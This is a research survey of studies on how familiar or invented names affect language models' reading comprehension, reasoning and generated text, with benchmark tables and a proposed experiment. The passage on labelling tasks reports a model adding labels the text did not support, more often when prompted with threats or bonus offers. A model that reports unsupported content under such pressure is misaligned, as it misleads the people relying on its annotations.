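Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, used invented names to test reading without help or interference from memory. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer and wrote three versions of each. In one example, the text states that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights (true), that she fought for immigrants' rights (false), or that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights (imaginary). In another, they renamed the stew bigos "Zorg".

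GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral all scored almost perfectly on the imaginary statements, only slightly lower than on the true ones. On the false statements, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 out of 100, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. When the answer was in a single plain sentence, an unfamiliar name therefore had almost no effect on scores, but they fell a lot if the sentence contradicted what the model had learned in training.

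The models had much more trouble when the text didn't assert the fact. If the text said only that the Zogloxians "might have fought" for women's rights, or would have done so in a more progressive society, the prompt's instructions made "None" the correct answer to what they fought for. The models often answered "women's rights" anyway. Most models made this mistake more often about real people and things than about invented ones when the fact was true, and less often when it was false. A stored fact evidently made them more likely to treat a possibility as an assertion. Instructions to ignore prior knowledge reduced the problem in these models but didn't remove it.

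Invented names also make errors easier to interpret. When a text makes a false statement about something with a familiar name, a wrong answer may come from a conflict with what the model learned in training, and not from poor reading. The invented names must be unknown to the model, so even those that look like nonsense need checking. "Zorg", for example, is the Dutch word for "care".

### Paired documents in MemoReason

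*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether familiarity helps when a model has to combine several facts. It uses the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, including companies, space missions, natural disasters and famous people. Each document has 12 questions, for a total of 1,200, and ten fictitious versions, for a total of 12,000 fictitious question-and-answer pairs. The factual and fictitious versions come from the same template, so the sentences and the steps needed to reach the answer stay the same.

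The 12 questions cover four types of task. Extractive questions ask for something the document states outright. Arithmetic questions need a calculation, temporal questions need reasoning about dates or durations, and inference questions need some other kind of reasoning. Each type has one question whose answer changes with the swap, one whose answer stays the same, and one that the document doesn't answer, so the model should reply that it can't be determined.

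The researchers replaced numbers and dates as well as names. To keep the fictitious documents coherent, they wrote rules for each one:

- A phrase such as "among the 10 selected players" must keep a number of at least two.
- If the original has 14 casualties, made up of 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up.
- Dates and quantities must stay in the same order, so that no event happens before its cause.
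- New values must stay close to the originals, so that nobody lives to be 800.

A solver then picked numbers that satisfied the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the invented names, and the researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to check that they didn't exist. Linked words, such as the names of a place and its inhabitants, changed together. If a description such as "the greatest sprinter" would still have identified the original, the researchers usually made it vaguer. Fifteen people checked the material, which took about 200 hours, and changed almost half of the AI-drafted questions and answers.

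One fictitious document describes Velanthor, a country that was liberated in 1938 and whose Sovereign Pact Stability Council was formed in 1949. When asked how many years passed between the two events, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9, while a version of the same model that reasons before answering correctly answered 11.

The table shows accuracy on all 1,200 questions, followed by the change in accuracy, in points, on questions whose answers changed with the swap. "Reasoning" combines the arithmetic, temporal and inference questions.

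| Model | Real, all questions | Fictitious, all questions | Change, reasoning | Change, inference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −7.8 | −9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −8.0 | −11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | −6.6 | −10.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | −7.0 | −11.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −10.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −6.5 | −8.1 |
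| Llama 3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | −6.6 | −12.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | −8.1 | −7.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | −7.8 | −15.7 |

All nine models did worse on fictitious reasoning questions with changed answers, and every drop is statistically significant. The paper's headline figure of 15.7% is the largest drop for any model on any type of question. It is based on 100 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 24.8 points. Across all 1,200 questions, the drops range from 1.3 to 5.3 points. Drops of this size can still mean many more errors for a strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 4.3% of the questions wrong with the real documents and 7.7% with the fictitious ones.

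The swap had less effect when the answer stayed the same. On reasoning questions of this kind, changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a significant loss. On extractive questions, models lost between 1.9 and 9.3 points when the answer was a new name or number, but at most 3.3 when it stayed the same. Part of the loss may therefore come from difficulty producing an unfamiliar answer, and not only from difficulty reasoning about an unfamiliar subject. However, the questions whose answers changed are not the same questions as those whose answers stayed the same, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

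The main comparison replaces numbers as well as names, so it doesn't isolate the effect of names. Tighidet and colleagues tested the two changes separately on three models, using the 400 questions whose answers don't change. Replacing only names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while replacing only numbers and dates made no clear difference. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score fell significantly, by 4.5 points, with new numbers and dates, but its 1.7-point drop with new names was uncertain. Neither change had a clear effect on OLMo-3-7B-Think. It is unknown how much of the larger drop on questions with changed answers comes from names.

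### Errors that don't repeat the old answer

Tighidet and colleagues tested the simplest explanation for the drop, that models recall the answer instead of reasoning. If so, a model asked about Velanthor would give the number of years that is correct for the real country behind the template. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers about fictitious documents matched the original factual answer, depending on the model.

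Invented names might keep the rate low because they give the model nothing to recognize. To check this, the researchers tested four models on documents that kept the real names but changed the numbers, so the names could still trigger the original answer, which was now wrong. That answer appeared in only 2.0% to 3.2% of errors, so direct recall explains very few mistakes even when the names are familiar.

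The test doesn't rule out that recall helps models get the real versions right. A model that is unsure of its calculation could settle on the correct result because it agrees with a stored fact. In the fictitious version, where no stored fact agrees with the correct result, the model might make any of several errors, few of which would match the old answer. The results for individual questions fit this explanation but don't prove it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the fictitious version wrong for 5.5% of the questions it answered correctly in the real version, but it got the real version wrong for only 2.1% of those it answered correctly in the fictitious version.

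Familiar names could also help less directly, because a model may keep track of people and places more easily when it has a well-developed internal representation of each name. Experiments by Morand and colleagues on recovering names from hidden states would suggest this. Tighidet and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, and they do not settle on a mechanism.

Six of seven models were slightly less accurate on documents that mixed real and invented details than on wholly invented ones. Their accuracy was lowest with 50% or 80% of the details replaced, and 0.4 to 0.9 points higher with all of them replaced. This may be because a document that places a real person in an invented city conflicts with what the model has stored, while a wholly invented document does not. The differences are so small, though, that they could be due to chance.

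More reasoning didn't close the gap between real and fictitious subjects. OLMo-3-7B-Think beat the Instruct version by more on reasoning questions about real subjects (15.0 points) than on those about fictitious ones (12.6 points). For GPT-OSS-20B, the overall gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort, though the increase was not significant. Calderon and colleagues had found that reasoning helps models recover stored facts. If it does the same here, it could improve answers about real subjects at least as much as answers about fictitious ones.

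### Name frequency and the size of the drop

If models do better on real documents because of exposure during pretraining, replacing the names should reduce accuracy more on documents with more common names. Tighidet and colleagues tested this on one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. For each of the 100 documents, they averaged how often its names occurred in the model's training text, took log₁₀(1 + average), and compared the result with the drop in accuracy on that document.

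The correlation was −0.103 (95% confidence interval −0.252 to 0.028), slightly negative where the exposure hypothesis predicts a positive value. The interval includes zero but excludes all but very small positive correlations. For this model and measure, the result is evidence against the idea that a document's average name frequency usefully predicts how much swapping names will hurt performance.

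It is much weaker evidence against an effect of exposure in general. All the documents are about well-known subjects, so the comparison is only between famous and very famous names. If a model benefits from familiarity once it has seen a name often enough, further mentions might make no difference within this range. The average is also crude. If a document names an engineer who appears 500 times in the corpus and a country that appears 100 million times, the average depends almost entirely on the country, even if every question is about the engineer. String counts also contain errors.

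The size of the drop is also imprecise, because each document has only 12 questions. The drop also includes the effect of changing the numbers. Both problems add noise, which pushes a correlation towards zero. A better test would replace one name at a time, leave the numbers unchanged, and compare questions that depend on names with very different frequencies.

### Renamed television characters

Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, found a much larger drop when they replaced the names of characters in six tests based on television series, films and novels. The paper reports the largest fall in accuracy as 45.2% in the abstract, 45.8% in the introduction and 46.2 points in the detailed results. The table shows scores before and after the swap. The tests use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

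| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess who is speaking | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Find mentions of the criminal | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Summarize an episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Link mentions of the same character | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Identify a personality trait | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
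| Answer a question from the dialogue | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |

The largest drops come from guessing speakers, which doesn't meet the first condition for a name swap. The model is given dialogue from a series such as *Friends*, with the speakers replaced by labels like P0 and P1, and has to match the labels to characters. A short scene may not establish that the sarcastic speaker is Chandler, but a model can learn this from its training text, as a viewer would from other episodes. Renaming Chandler to Jingjing removes the information the model needs, and even perfect reasoning might not recover it.

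Jiang and Ferraro tried to make up for this by adding short character descriptions written by GPT-4, but these hardly changed the scores. The descriptions are brief and general. Monica, for example, is "responsible, caring, and organized", a description that could fit lines in many scenes.

The drops are much smaller when the passage contains the answer. Scores on questions about the dialogue fell by 2.8 to 5.7 points, closer to the results in MemoReason. This suggests that much of the 46-point drop reflects how much models rely on knowing the series to guess the speaker.

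In the other tasks too, the swap changed more than the familiarity of the names. The researchers gave American characters Chinese names to make the source of a scene harder for models to recognize, and these worked better than English replacements. But the swap also created a cultural mismatch, because only the main characters were renamed. The study describes the replacements as keeping each character's gender, but the list for *Friends* changes Monica to Bojing and Joey to Cuixia, and an appendix labels it "with gender swap". The descriptions that GPT-4 wrote from the altered scenes call Bojing "he" and Cuixia "she". Where the dialogue still had the original pronouns, the new names would have made it harder to follow.

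Jiang and Ferraro also told models to reason from relationships and personality and not from memory, but this prompt accounts for little of the drop. It lowered GPT-4o's score on renamed speakers by only another 0.5 points. With the original names, similar instructions lowered the score from 78% to about 70%, while telling the model to rely on memory made almost no difference. GPT-4o was apparently already relying on memory without being told to.

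The researchers also had three people answer 100 questions before and after the swap. Two had never seen the series, and their scores changed by +0.9 and −2.7 points. The third knew it and lost 7.2 points, although the main text gives the largest change as 2.2. No one found a question unsolvable. The person who could draw on memory of the series lost the most, but three participants provide only weak evidence, and everyone saw the original version first, so practice may have hidden some of the loss.

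*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) controlled its name replacement better. It used 508 multiple-choice questions to test whether models can detect mock politeness in scenes with named characters. The researchers made two full sets of pseudonyms, replaced titles that contained names, and kept each character's rank and relationships. They also removed questions that depended on a name. Averaged over the two sets, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.7 points in four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. A model trained for the task kept its accuracy. Replacing names therefore still affects recent models, but much less than it affected speaker guessing.

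### Famous names in uninformative texts

Wang and Song (2026) tested the opposite case in *When the Text Is Silent*, using texts that deliberately leave out what the task asks for. They gave the ordinary people in these texts the names of 995 public figures, chosen for their Wikipedia page views, and asked three commercial models to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender. The instructions allowed only labels that the text stated or clearly implied, and included the option "cannot determine".

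Each public figure had up to four control names. One shared the first name, one shared the surname, one was a near miss that differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated name matched for region and gender. All the names went into the same text. The controls that share a first name or surname help rule out cultural and gender cues, and the near miss keeps most of the spelling but no longer names the person.

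When the text contradicted a model's parametric knowledge, for instance by describing a film star as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three models ever gave the label it had learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* likewise found that models follow a false document when the prompt restricts them to it.

The models differed when the text gave no relevant information. When a text said only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna labeled her occupation as entertainment. Across all the public figures, it filled in the remembered occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age group in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. It did this in about 1% of cases for near misses, and never for unrelated names or names that shared only a first name or surname with a public figure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose "cannot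 determine" for these three labels.

Of the labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied without support from the text, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would miss the problem. The task was to label what the text supports, and the model's approach would give the wrong label to a person who merely shares Sheryl Crow's name. One could still defend its reading, since a text about someone named Sheryl Crow is often about the singer.

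GPT-5.6 Luna filled in occupations 30.7 points more often than for unrelated names when the figure had attracted steady attention, but only 7.3 points more often when most of the attention came in a single month. Total page views made no clear difference. Steady attention may be a better sign than total page views that a name occurs often in training text, but this is a guess because Wang and Song did not count the names in any training corpus.

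In another experiment, the models read notes about job applicants and rated each applicant's suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, "based only on the note". The sparse notes contained only irrelevant details, for example that the applicant enjoyed baking bread and had adopted a dog called Biscuit. The table gives the average rating with an unrelated name and the change with other names.

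| Model | Unrelated name | Exact famous name | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.00 | 0.00 | No reliable change |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.08 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.70 | +0.22 | No reliable change |

The increases are small on a ten-point scale, and the evidence is stronger for Gemini than for GPT-5.6 Luna. Wang and Song first explored the data for 300 of the figures, then fixed their predictions and tested them on the other 695. The increase for Gemini replicated, at 0.30 points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it fell from 0.36 to 0.15 and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.14), so its overall increase of 0.22 is less certain.

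The near-miss names help to explain the increase in ratings. When Wang and Song asked directly, Gemini linked 95% of these names to the right public figure, and GPT-5.6 Luna linked 79%. Yet the names raised Gemini's ratings only slightly and did not reliably raise GPT-5.6 Luna's. Linking a similar name to a public figure was evidently not enough, and ratings rose mainly when the model could identify the applicant as that person.

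Mentioning a famous person could also affect the rating of an applicant with an ordinary name. Adding a sentence about the applicant once briefly meeting a public figure at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the note was sparse, but lowered it by 0.25 points when the note was detailed.

The wording of the labeling task also affected the labels. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in an occupation 8.7 points more often when the prompt included a threat to remove inaccurate annotators, and 12.4 points more often when it included a bonus offer for specific labels. Reminding the model that the person might only share a name with someone famous eliminated the unsupported labels for occupation, age and country, as did replacing the name with "[PERSON]". In texts whose pronouns made the person's gender clear, however, the reminder lowered the model's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%,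 while hiding the name raised it to 100%.

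## How names change the text a model writes

A model's one-word answer to a question about Poland's capital shows which source it used. A biography or summary contains dozens of statements, and the model can copy each one from the prompt, recall it from its weights or make it up. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o four short sentences about the Boeing 717, including that it is a twin-engine jet airliner. GPT-4o repeated these points and added that the plane can carry up to 117 passengers, which was not in the prompt.

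Additions like this are hard to notice because they don't contradict anything in the prompt. They may also be true and useful. Someone who wants an introduction to the Boeing 717 would probably welcome the seating capacity, but someone who wants a summary of a particular document would not. A name can also affect a text without adding facts. If the training text about a politician is mostly hostile, a model may write in a hostile tone about anyone with the same first name.

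### Tracing each statement to a source

To find out how much of a model's text comes from its weights, Tao and colleagues first had GPT-4o rewrite 200 Wikipedia articles as sentences containing one fact each, so a sentence giving Mariah Carey's date and place of birth became two. They then gave each of nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences about a topic, with the request "With this information, tell me about [topic]."

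The researchers split each response in the same way. Software scored every sentence from 0 to 1 for how well the supplied sentences supported it. Sentences above 0.5 counted as contextual knowledge and the rest as parametric knowledge. About 10% of the scores were ambiguous, but the overall pattern stayed the same when they left out every sentence scoring between 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows the share of each model's sentences that counted as parametric.

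| Model | 10 supplied sentences | 30 supplied sentences | 50 supplied sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 34% | 31% |
| Phi-3 | 76% | 58% | 51% |
| Average of all nine | 44% | 33% | 33% |

The paper gives the parametric share as about 30%, which holds for prompts with at least 30 sentences. At that length, the share was between 25% and 35% for every model except Phi-3, the weakest at using the prompt. The share also depends on the instruction. In a smaller test with 20 topics, the models added very little of their own when instructed to use only the supplied context.

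None of the models used all the facts in the prompt, so running out of supplied facts doesn't explain why they added others. With 25 or more sentences, GPT-4o drew mainly on the first quarter of the prompt, and it left out later facts while adding some that the prompt didn't contain.

These percentages measure whether the prompt supports a statement, which doesn't establish where the model got it. The models had probably seen the Wikipedia articles in training, so they may have recalled some of the facts that the method counts as contextual. The method also counts an invented statement as parametric, even if the weights hold no such fact. The researchers checked the parametric sentences against Wikipedia to separate true additions from invented ones. The additions were less accurate when the prompt was very short, and their accuracy levelled off once the prompt supplied about ten sentences.

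Another test used a topic the models had probably not seen, the pro-Palestinian protests at universities in April 2024. When given 50 sentences, the models added little. This would be expected if models add less when they have stored less, but the test covered only one topic. Tao and colleagues did not compare common topics with rare ones among the 200 articles.

### Longer prompts with irrelevant text

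In that experiment, longer prompts contained more relevant facts, and the parametric share fell or stayed level. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) instead lengthened prompts with irrelevant text, and found that models relied more on their weights.

They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1-8B. For each model, they chose 300 examples in which its own answer never varied. They gave the model a passage that either agreed with this answer or supported a different one, and surrounded the passage with unrelated text. The longest prompts had roughly 30,000 tokens for Mistral and 120,000 for Llama. The passages came from Pham and colleagues' collection on shared names, so a conflicting passage could be accurate but about a namesake.

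Both models followed the passage more often when it agreed with their stored answer. The gap widened as the prompt grew and reached 10 percentage points for Llama. When the passage disagreed, longer prompts made the models more likely to give the stored answer.

With a long prompt, the model may answer from memory because it fails to find the passage among so much other text, rather than because the prompt's length makes it favor memory over the passage. A second experiment fits this explanation. Fu and colleagues used STRING, which changes how a model represents the positions of tokens and helps it find information in long prompts. With STRING, the models did better when the context held the right answer, but worse when the context was irrelevant or misleading and the right answer was in their weights, because they took wrong answers from the context.

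Some questions require a model to combine knowledge from training with information in the prompt. To say what the author of *The Stranger* likes best, a model has to recall that Albert Camus wrote it and then find a sentence about Camus in the prompt. Qwen2.5 models improved steadily with size on such questions, but Llama 3.1-70B did barely better than Llama 3.1-8B.

All answers in the main experiments were at most 32 tokens long. The results therefore show that irrelevant text can shift a short answer towards what the model remembers from training, but they don't show that an article written from a long prompt contains more remembered facts than one written from a short prompt.

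### "Donald is a"

Early evidence that a name alone can change a whole text came from models that continued a prompt. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) tested eight such models from 2018 and 2019, including four sizes of GPT-2, to see whether they treat a first name as a reference to a famous person when nothing in the prompt suggests one.

The first test measured next-word probabilities after a first name. After "Donald" alone, the largest GPT-2 model gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. The probability rose to 99.0% when the prompt was about a CNN report, and was still 34.1% when the prompt introduced Donald as the writer's best friend. The table shows the most probable next word after eight first names of people often in the US news. Rank 1 is the most common first name for that gender in the 1990 US census.

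| First name | Person in the news | Media mentions | Rank of first name | Most probable next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump | 2,844,894 | 15 | Trump (70.8%) |
| Hillary | Clinton | 373,952 | 788 | Clinton (80.9%) |
| Robert | Mueller | 322,466 | 3 | B. (2.1%) |
| Bernie | Sanders | 97,104 | 757 | Sanders (66.8%) |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu | 65,863 | 66 | Netanyahu (10.8%) |
| Elizabeth | Warren | 58,370 | 5 | A comma (4.7%) |
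| Marco | Rubio | 56,224 | 363 | Rubio (15.2%) |
| Richard | Nixon | 55,911 | 7 | B. (2.1%) |

These results seem to depend on what share of a first name's occurrences refer to one person, not just on how often the media mention that person. Robert Mueller had more than three times as many media mentions as Bernie Sanders, yet "Robert" did not make GPT-2 predict "Mueller", while "Bernie" strongly predicted "Sanders". Robert is a much more common first name than Bernie. Eight names are too few to establish this explanation, and the counts come from news media, not from GPT-2's training text.

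The type of training text also mattered. On average across four prompts, the largest GPT-2 model, trained on web pages, completed the names of 44.7% of the people in the news. The original GPT, trained on fiction, did so for 5.3%. Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia, completed the names of 42.2% of the historical figures but 15.2% of the people in the news.

The group then tested longer passages by having the models write 50 continuations of "[name] is a", each up to 150 tokens long, for each of the most common US first names and the first names of people in the news. They removed the name and trained simple classifiers to tell from the remaining words which of two names the text was about. For the largest GPT-2 model, the average F1 score over all names was 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Bernie scored 0.97, Hillary 0.87 and Donald 0.92, evidently because texts about Donald contained words that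 texts about other men did not.

The tone of the texts also differed between names. A sentiment classifier gave the largest GPT-2 model's texts about Donald an average negativity of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for all names. But its texts about Alice scored even higher, at 0.62, and Alice was not one of the names in the news, so fame can't be the only cause of an unusual tone. A name's other meanings can also affect the text. "Virginia" and "Irma" were easy to recognize, probably because Virginia is a state and Irma was a widely reported hurricane.

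GPT-2's task was to continue text as a web page might, with no instructions to follow. On web pages from that time, a sentence starting with "Donald" was often about Trump, so predicting text about him was reasonable. This becomes a problem when someone uses the model to write about another Donald.

Further training can weaken such associations. Shwartz and colleagues also swapped two people's names in short passages and checked whether a question-answering model changed its answer when it should not have. A version of RoBERTa, also from 2019, did so in 9.8% of cases on average after training on reading questions, and in 34.6% of cases that involved the name Hillary. After training on Winogrande, a set of puzzles that use first names without referring to anyone in particular, the average was 2.5%. Wang and Song's study found that famous names had small effects on applicant ratings, which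 suggests that current models carry over these associations less than GPT-2 did, although the study measured ratings rather than generated text.

### Real, mismatched and invented names

The prompt "Donald is a" supplies no facts, so the model has to get everything else from its weights. In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) supplied the facts and varied the names. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a "place of birth" link from a person to a city. Axelsson and Skantze took 70 graphs about real people from Wikidata, each with seven facts, and asked GPT-3.5 to turn them into text.

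The researchers made two more versions of every graph with the same structure. In the mismatched version, which they call counterfactual, they replaced each entity with another real one of the same type, so a real person might have someone else's birthplace and employer. In the fictional version, they used made-up replacements generated by GPT-3. Each version had 210 texts and 490 facts. They then checked whether each text stated, omitted or contradicted each fact, and whether it added anything.

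| Version | Facts stated | Facts left out | Facts contradicted | Texts with added information (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 |
| Mismatched | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

The total number of errors hardly changed, with 19 in the real version, 20 in the mismatched one and 22 in the fictional one, but the type of error did. The model mostly contradicted facts when the entities were real and mostly omitted facts when they were fictional, and this difference was statistically significant.

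The contradictions could arise because a model writes facts about a person that it learned in training instead of those in the graph. Axelsson and Skantze did not check whether the contradicting statements matched other facts about the person, so the cause could be different. Some Wikidata entries are also wrong, and a model that wrote the correct fact would have been marked wrong. The statistical test treated all 490 facts as independent, although each text contained seven of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

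Texts about real people contained added information slightly more often, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.80). In all three versions, the model often added that the person was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent. It did this for invented people too, so it was probably following the usual form of a biography or obituary. The count therefore mixes facts about a particular person with conventions of the genre. Both come from the weights, but only the facts should depend on the name.

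Hired raters gave the real version an average coherence score of 72.0%, the mismatched version 69.7% and the fictional version 67.6%. Only the gap between the real and mismatched versions was significant after adjustment for differences between raters. The mismatched facts themselves may have caused this gap. For example, one graph had a person born in 1975 take part in a sporting event in 1970, which would be incoherent in any wording.

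### Obituaries from altered data

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, kept famous names but changed other facts about the people. They collected data on 167 well-known scientists, including Albert Einstein and Louis Pasteur, and made versions with half or all of the entries replaced by other scientists' data. The name, age and gender always stayed the same. GPT-3.5 wrote an obituary from each version. In one of them, the philosopher Herbert Spencer is a pharmacist and the son of Lord Byron, and dies in Vienna.

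The experiment tested SymGen, a method designed to make generated text easier to check. The model writes a placeholder that refers to the birthplace in the data, and a program fills in the value. As long as the model uses the placeholder, it cannot replace the altered birthplace with one from its training data.

The researchers scored the obituaries by having GPT-3.5 answer questions such as "Where did X die?" from the text alone and comparing its answers with the data. The last column leaves out questions for which GPT-3.5 found no answer.

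| Examples in the prompt | Method | Answers matching the data | No answer found | Matching, when it found an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary text | 69.1% | 14.1% | 80.4% |
| None | Placeholders | 71.8% | 14.6% | 84.1% |
| Two | Ordinary text | 79.3% | 5.5% | 84.0% |
| Two | Placeholders | 78.6% | 6.8% | 84.3% |

Placeholders helped a little when the prompt had no examples and made almost no difference when it had two. Adding examples had a larger effect, mainly because the obituaries then left out fewer facts. If GPT-3.5 had often replaced altered facts with remembered ones, placeholders would probably have helped more.

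However, the scores combine real and altered data, so they can't show whether the altered versions were harder to write. An answer also had to match the data exactly, so some apparent errors may be differences in wording. A model that uses placeholders can still rely on recall, because it writes the words between them. A sample obituary for the mathematician Niels Henrik Abel has a placeholder for his country but also calls him "a proud Norwegian citizen" in ordinary text. If the data had given Abel another nationality, the program could not have corrected this phrase.

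SymGen offers a more direct way to trace a text to its sources than scoring each sentence afterwards. Every filled placeholder has a known source, so a reader can focus on checking the remaining words. In a test with reports on basketball games, people took about 20% less time to check a text when they could see the links to the data.

### Role-play without the character's name

A prompt that asks a model to play Harry Potter usually describes the character, but the name also lets the model draw on what it learned about the books in training. To find out how much the name contributes, Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced it with "anonymous character" and kept the description. They put the name back into the responses before scoring them.

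One of their tests was CharacterEval, a set of Chinese dialogues with 77 characters. A model trained to score the responses rates each one from 1 to 5. Peng and Chen added a personality type from Myers–Briggs, a popular questionnaire that assigns people one of 16 four-letter types. They tested this on the 43 characters whose type was also listed on a public website. The table shows scores for consistency with the character. The personality types in the last column come from the models' own answers to the questionnaire while playing the unnamed character.

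| Model | Named (77 characters) | Unnamed (77 characters) | Unnamed (43 characters) | Unnamed, with personality type (43 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.25 | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.90 | 2.89 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 2.79 | 2.80 | 2.98 |

Removing the name made a significant difference only for GPT-4o, whose average score fell by less than 0.1 points. Its score for portraying the character's behavior fell most, from 2.84 to 2.61, while its scores for knowledge of the character fell only slightly. Peng and Chen conclude that hiding names reduces performance, but on this test the description seems to have supplied most of the information required for the task.

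On their second test, RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o mini compared pairs of responses, and the named versions won more often for all three models. Its instructions were to prefer responses with more knowledge and memories related to the role. A model that recalls extra scenes from a book will do well by this standard, even if it plays the character no better.

The unnamed characters were also not fully anonymous, because Peng and Chen hid only the name of the character the model was playing. In one example, a teacher's question about a flying lesson mentions Mr. Potter, Gryffindor and Quidditch. A model that knows the books could easily work out that the character is Draco Malfoy. The measured loss may therefore be smaller than with complete anonymity.

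For GPT-4o, adding a personality type raised the score by more than removing the name had lowered it. The model chose the type from the description it already had, so the type didn't restore any of the information lost with the name. Types that the website's visitors had voted for do contain outside information, but they helped less (2.88).

Another possible explanation is that adding a personality type led GPT-4o to write more like a script, which the scoring model scores higher. GPT-4o's score for portraying behavior rose from 2.54 to 3.34 and its score for varied expression from 2.02 to 2.94, while its scores for empathy, fluency and accurate knowledge fell. In the published examples, responses with a personality type contain more gestures, such as crossing one's arms. Two psychology students who knew *Harry Potter* also preferred Gemini's responses with a personality type, though their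 agreement with each other was only fair to moderate.

*ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison of named and unnamed characters, using what characters say and do in 143 literary works. A model receives a profile of the character, a record of earlier behavior and the current scene, then picks the character's next action from four options. One option comes from the book, and the other three fit the scene but not the character. The main test has 17,560 questions with book titles and character names removed.

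Qwen2.5-14B answered 77.0% of these questions correctly, and 86.0% after Gao and colleagues trained it on other actions from the same dataset. Two smaller models also gained about 9 points. Every model improved when the researchers supplied the titles and names, as one would expect if names bring back stored knowledge of a book. The trained models gained only 0.5 to 1.8 points from this added information, less than the untrained ones.

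Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that their trained models depend less on recognizing a character. That is plausible, but those models were also trained only on unnamed characters and had fewer wrong answers left to correct. The result confirms that a name adds something even when the prompt contains a profile and a history.

A character can also be recognizable without a name. In one question, a formerly cold employer's clerk arrives late. Many readers will recognize the employer as Scrooge from *A Christmas Carol*, who raises the clerk's salary and asks him to put more coal on the fire. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B instead chose an option in which the employer punishes the clerk. Either the model did not recognize the story or it did not use what it had stored about the ending. These questions all offer fixed options, so they show how a name affects a choice between actions, but not what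 a model would write freely. Gao and colleagues also tested free writing, but did not compare named and unnamed characters in that test.

### From fame to frequency

These studies compare famous names with invented names or no name, or test only famous names. None of them sorted names by how often they occur in a model's training text and then scored the texts the model wrote. The effect of pretraining frequency on generated text is therefore mostly inferred from fame. Replacing names also has the same side effects here as in reading tests.

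To test this directly, researchers would need an open model whose training text they can search, such as OLMo. They could choose 200 full names of similar length in tokens that occur anywhere from zero to millions of times in that text. They would also write 20 short fact sheets that could apply to almost anyone, such as one saying that a person opened a village library and gave a talk about gardening. The model would write one text for each combination of name and sheet, or 4,000 in total. Because every name would appear with the same sheets, differences between names could not come from the supplied facts.

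The researchers would then split each text into single claims and sort them into five groups:

- claims that the sheet supports
- claims that contradict the sheet
- added claims that are true of a real person with that name
- added claims about the person that are false or that nobody can confirm
- general remarks that would fit anyone

The third group is the clearest sign of recall. If μ is the expected number of such claims in a text, n is how often the name occurs in the training text and s is an adjustment for the fact sheet, a simple model is

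log μ = a + b · log₁₀(1 + n) + s.

For common names, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the expected number of recalled claims by eᵇ. If b = 0.3, for example, the model would be expected to recall about 35% more claims for a name that is ten times as common. If b were near zero, frequency would have little effect on how many claims the model adds.

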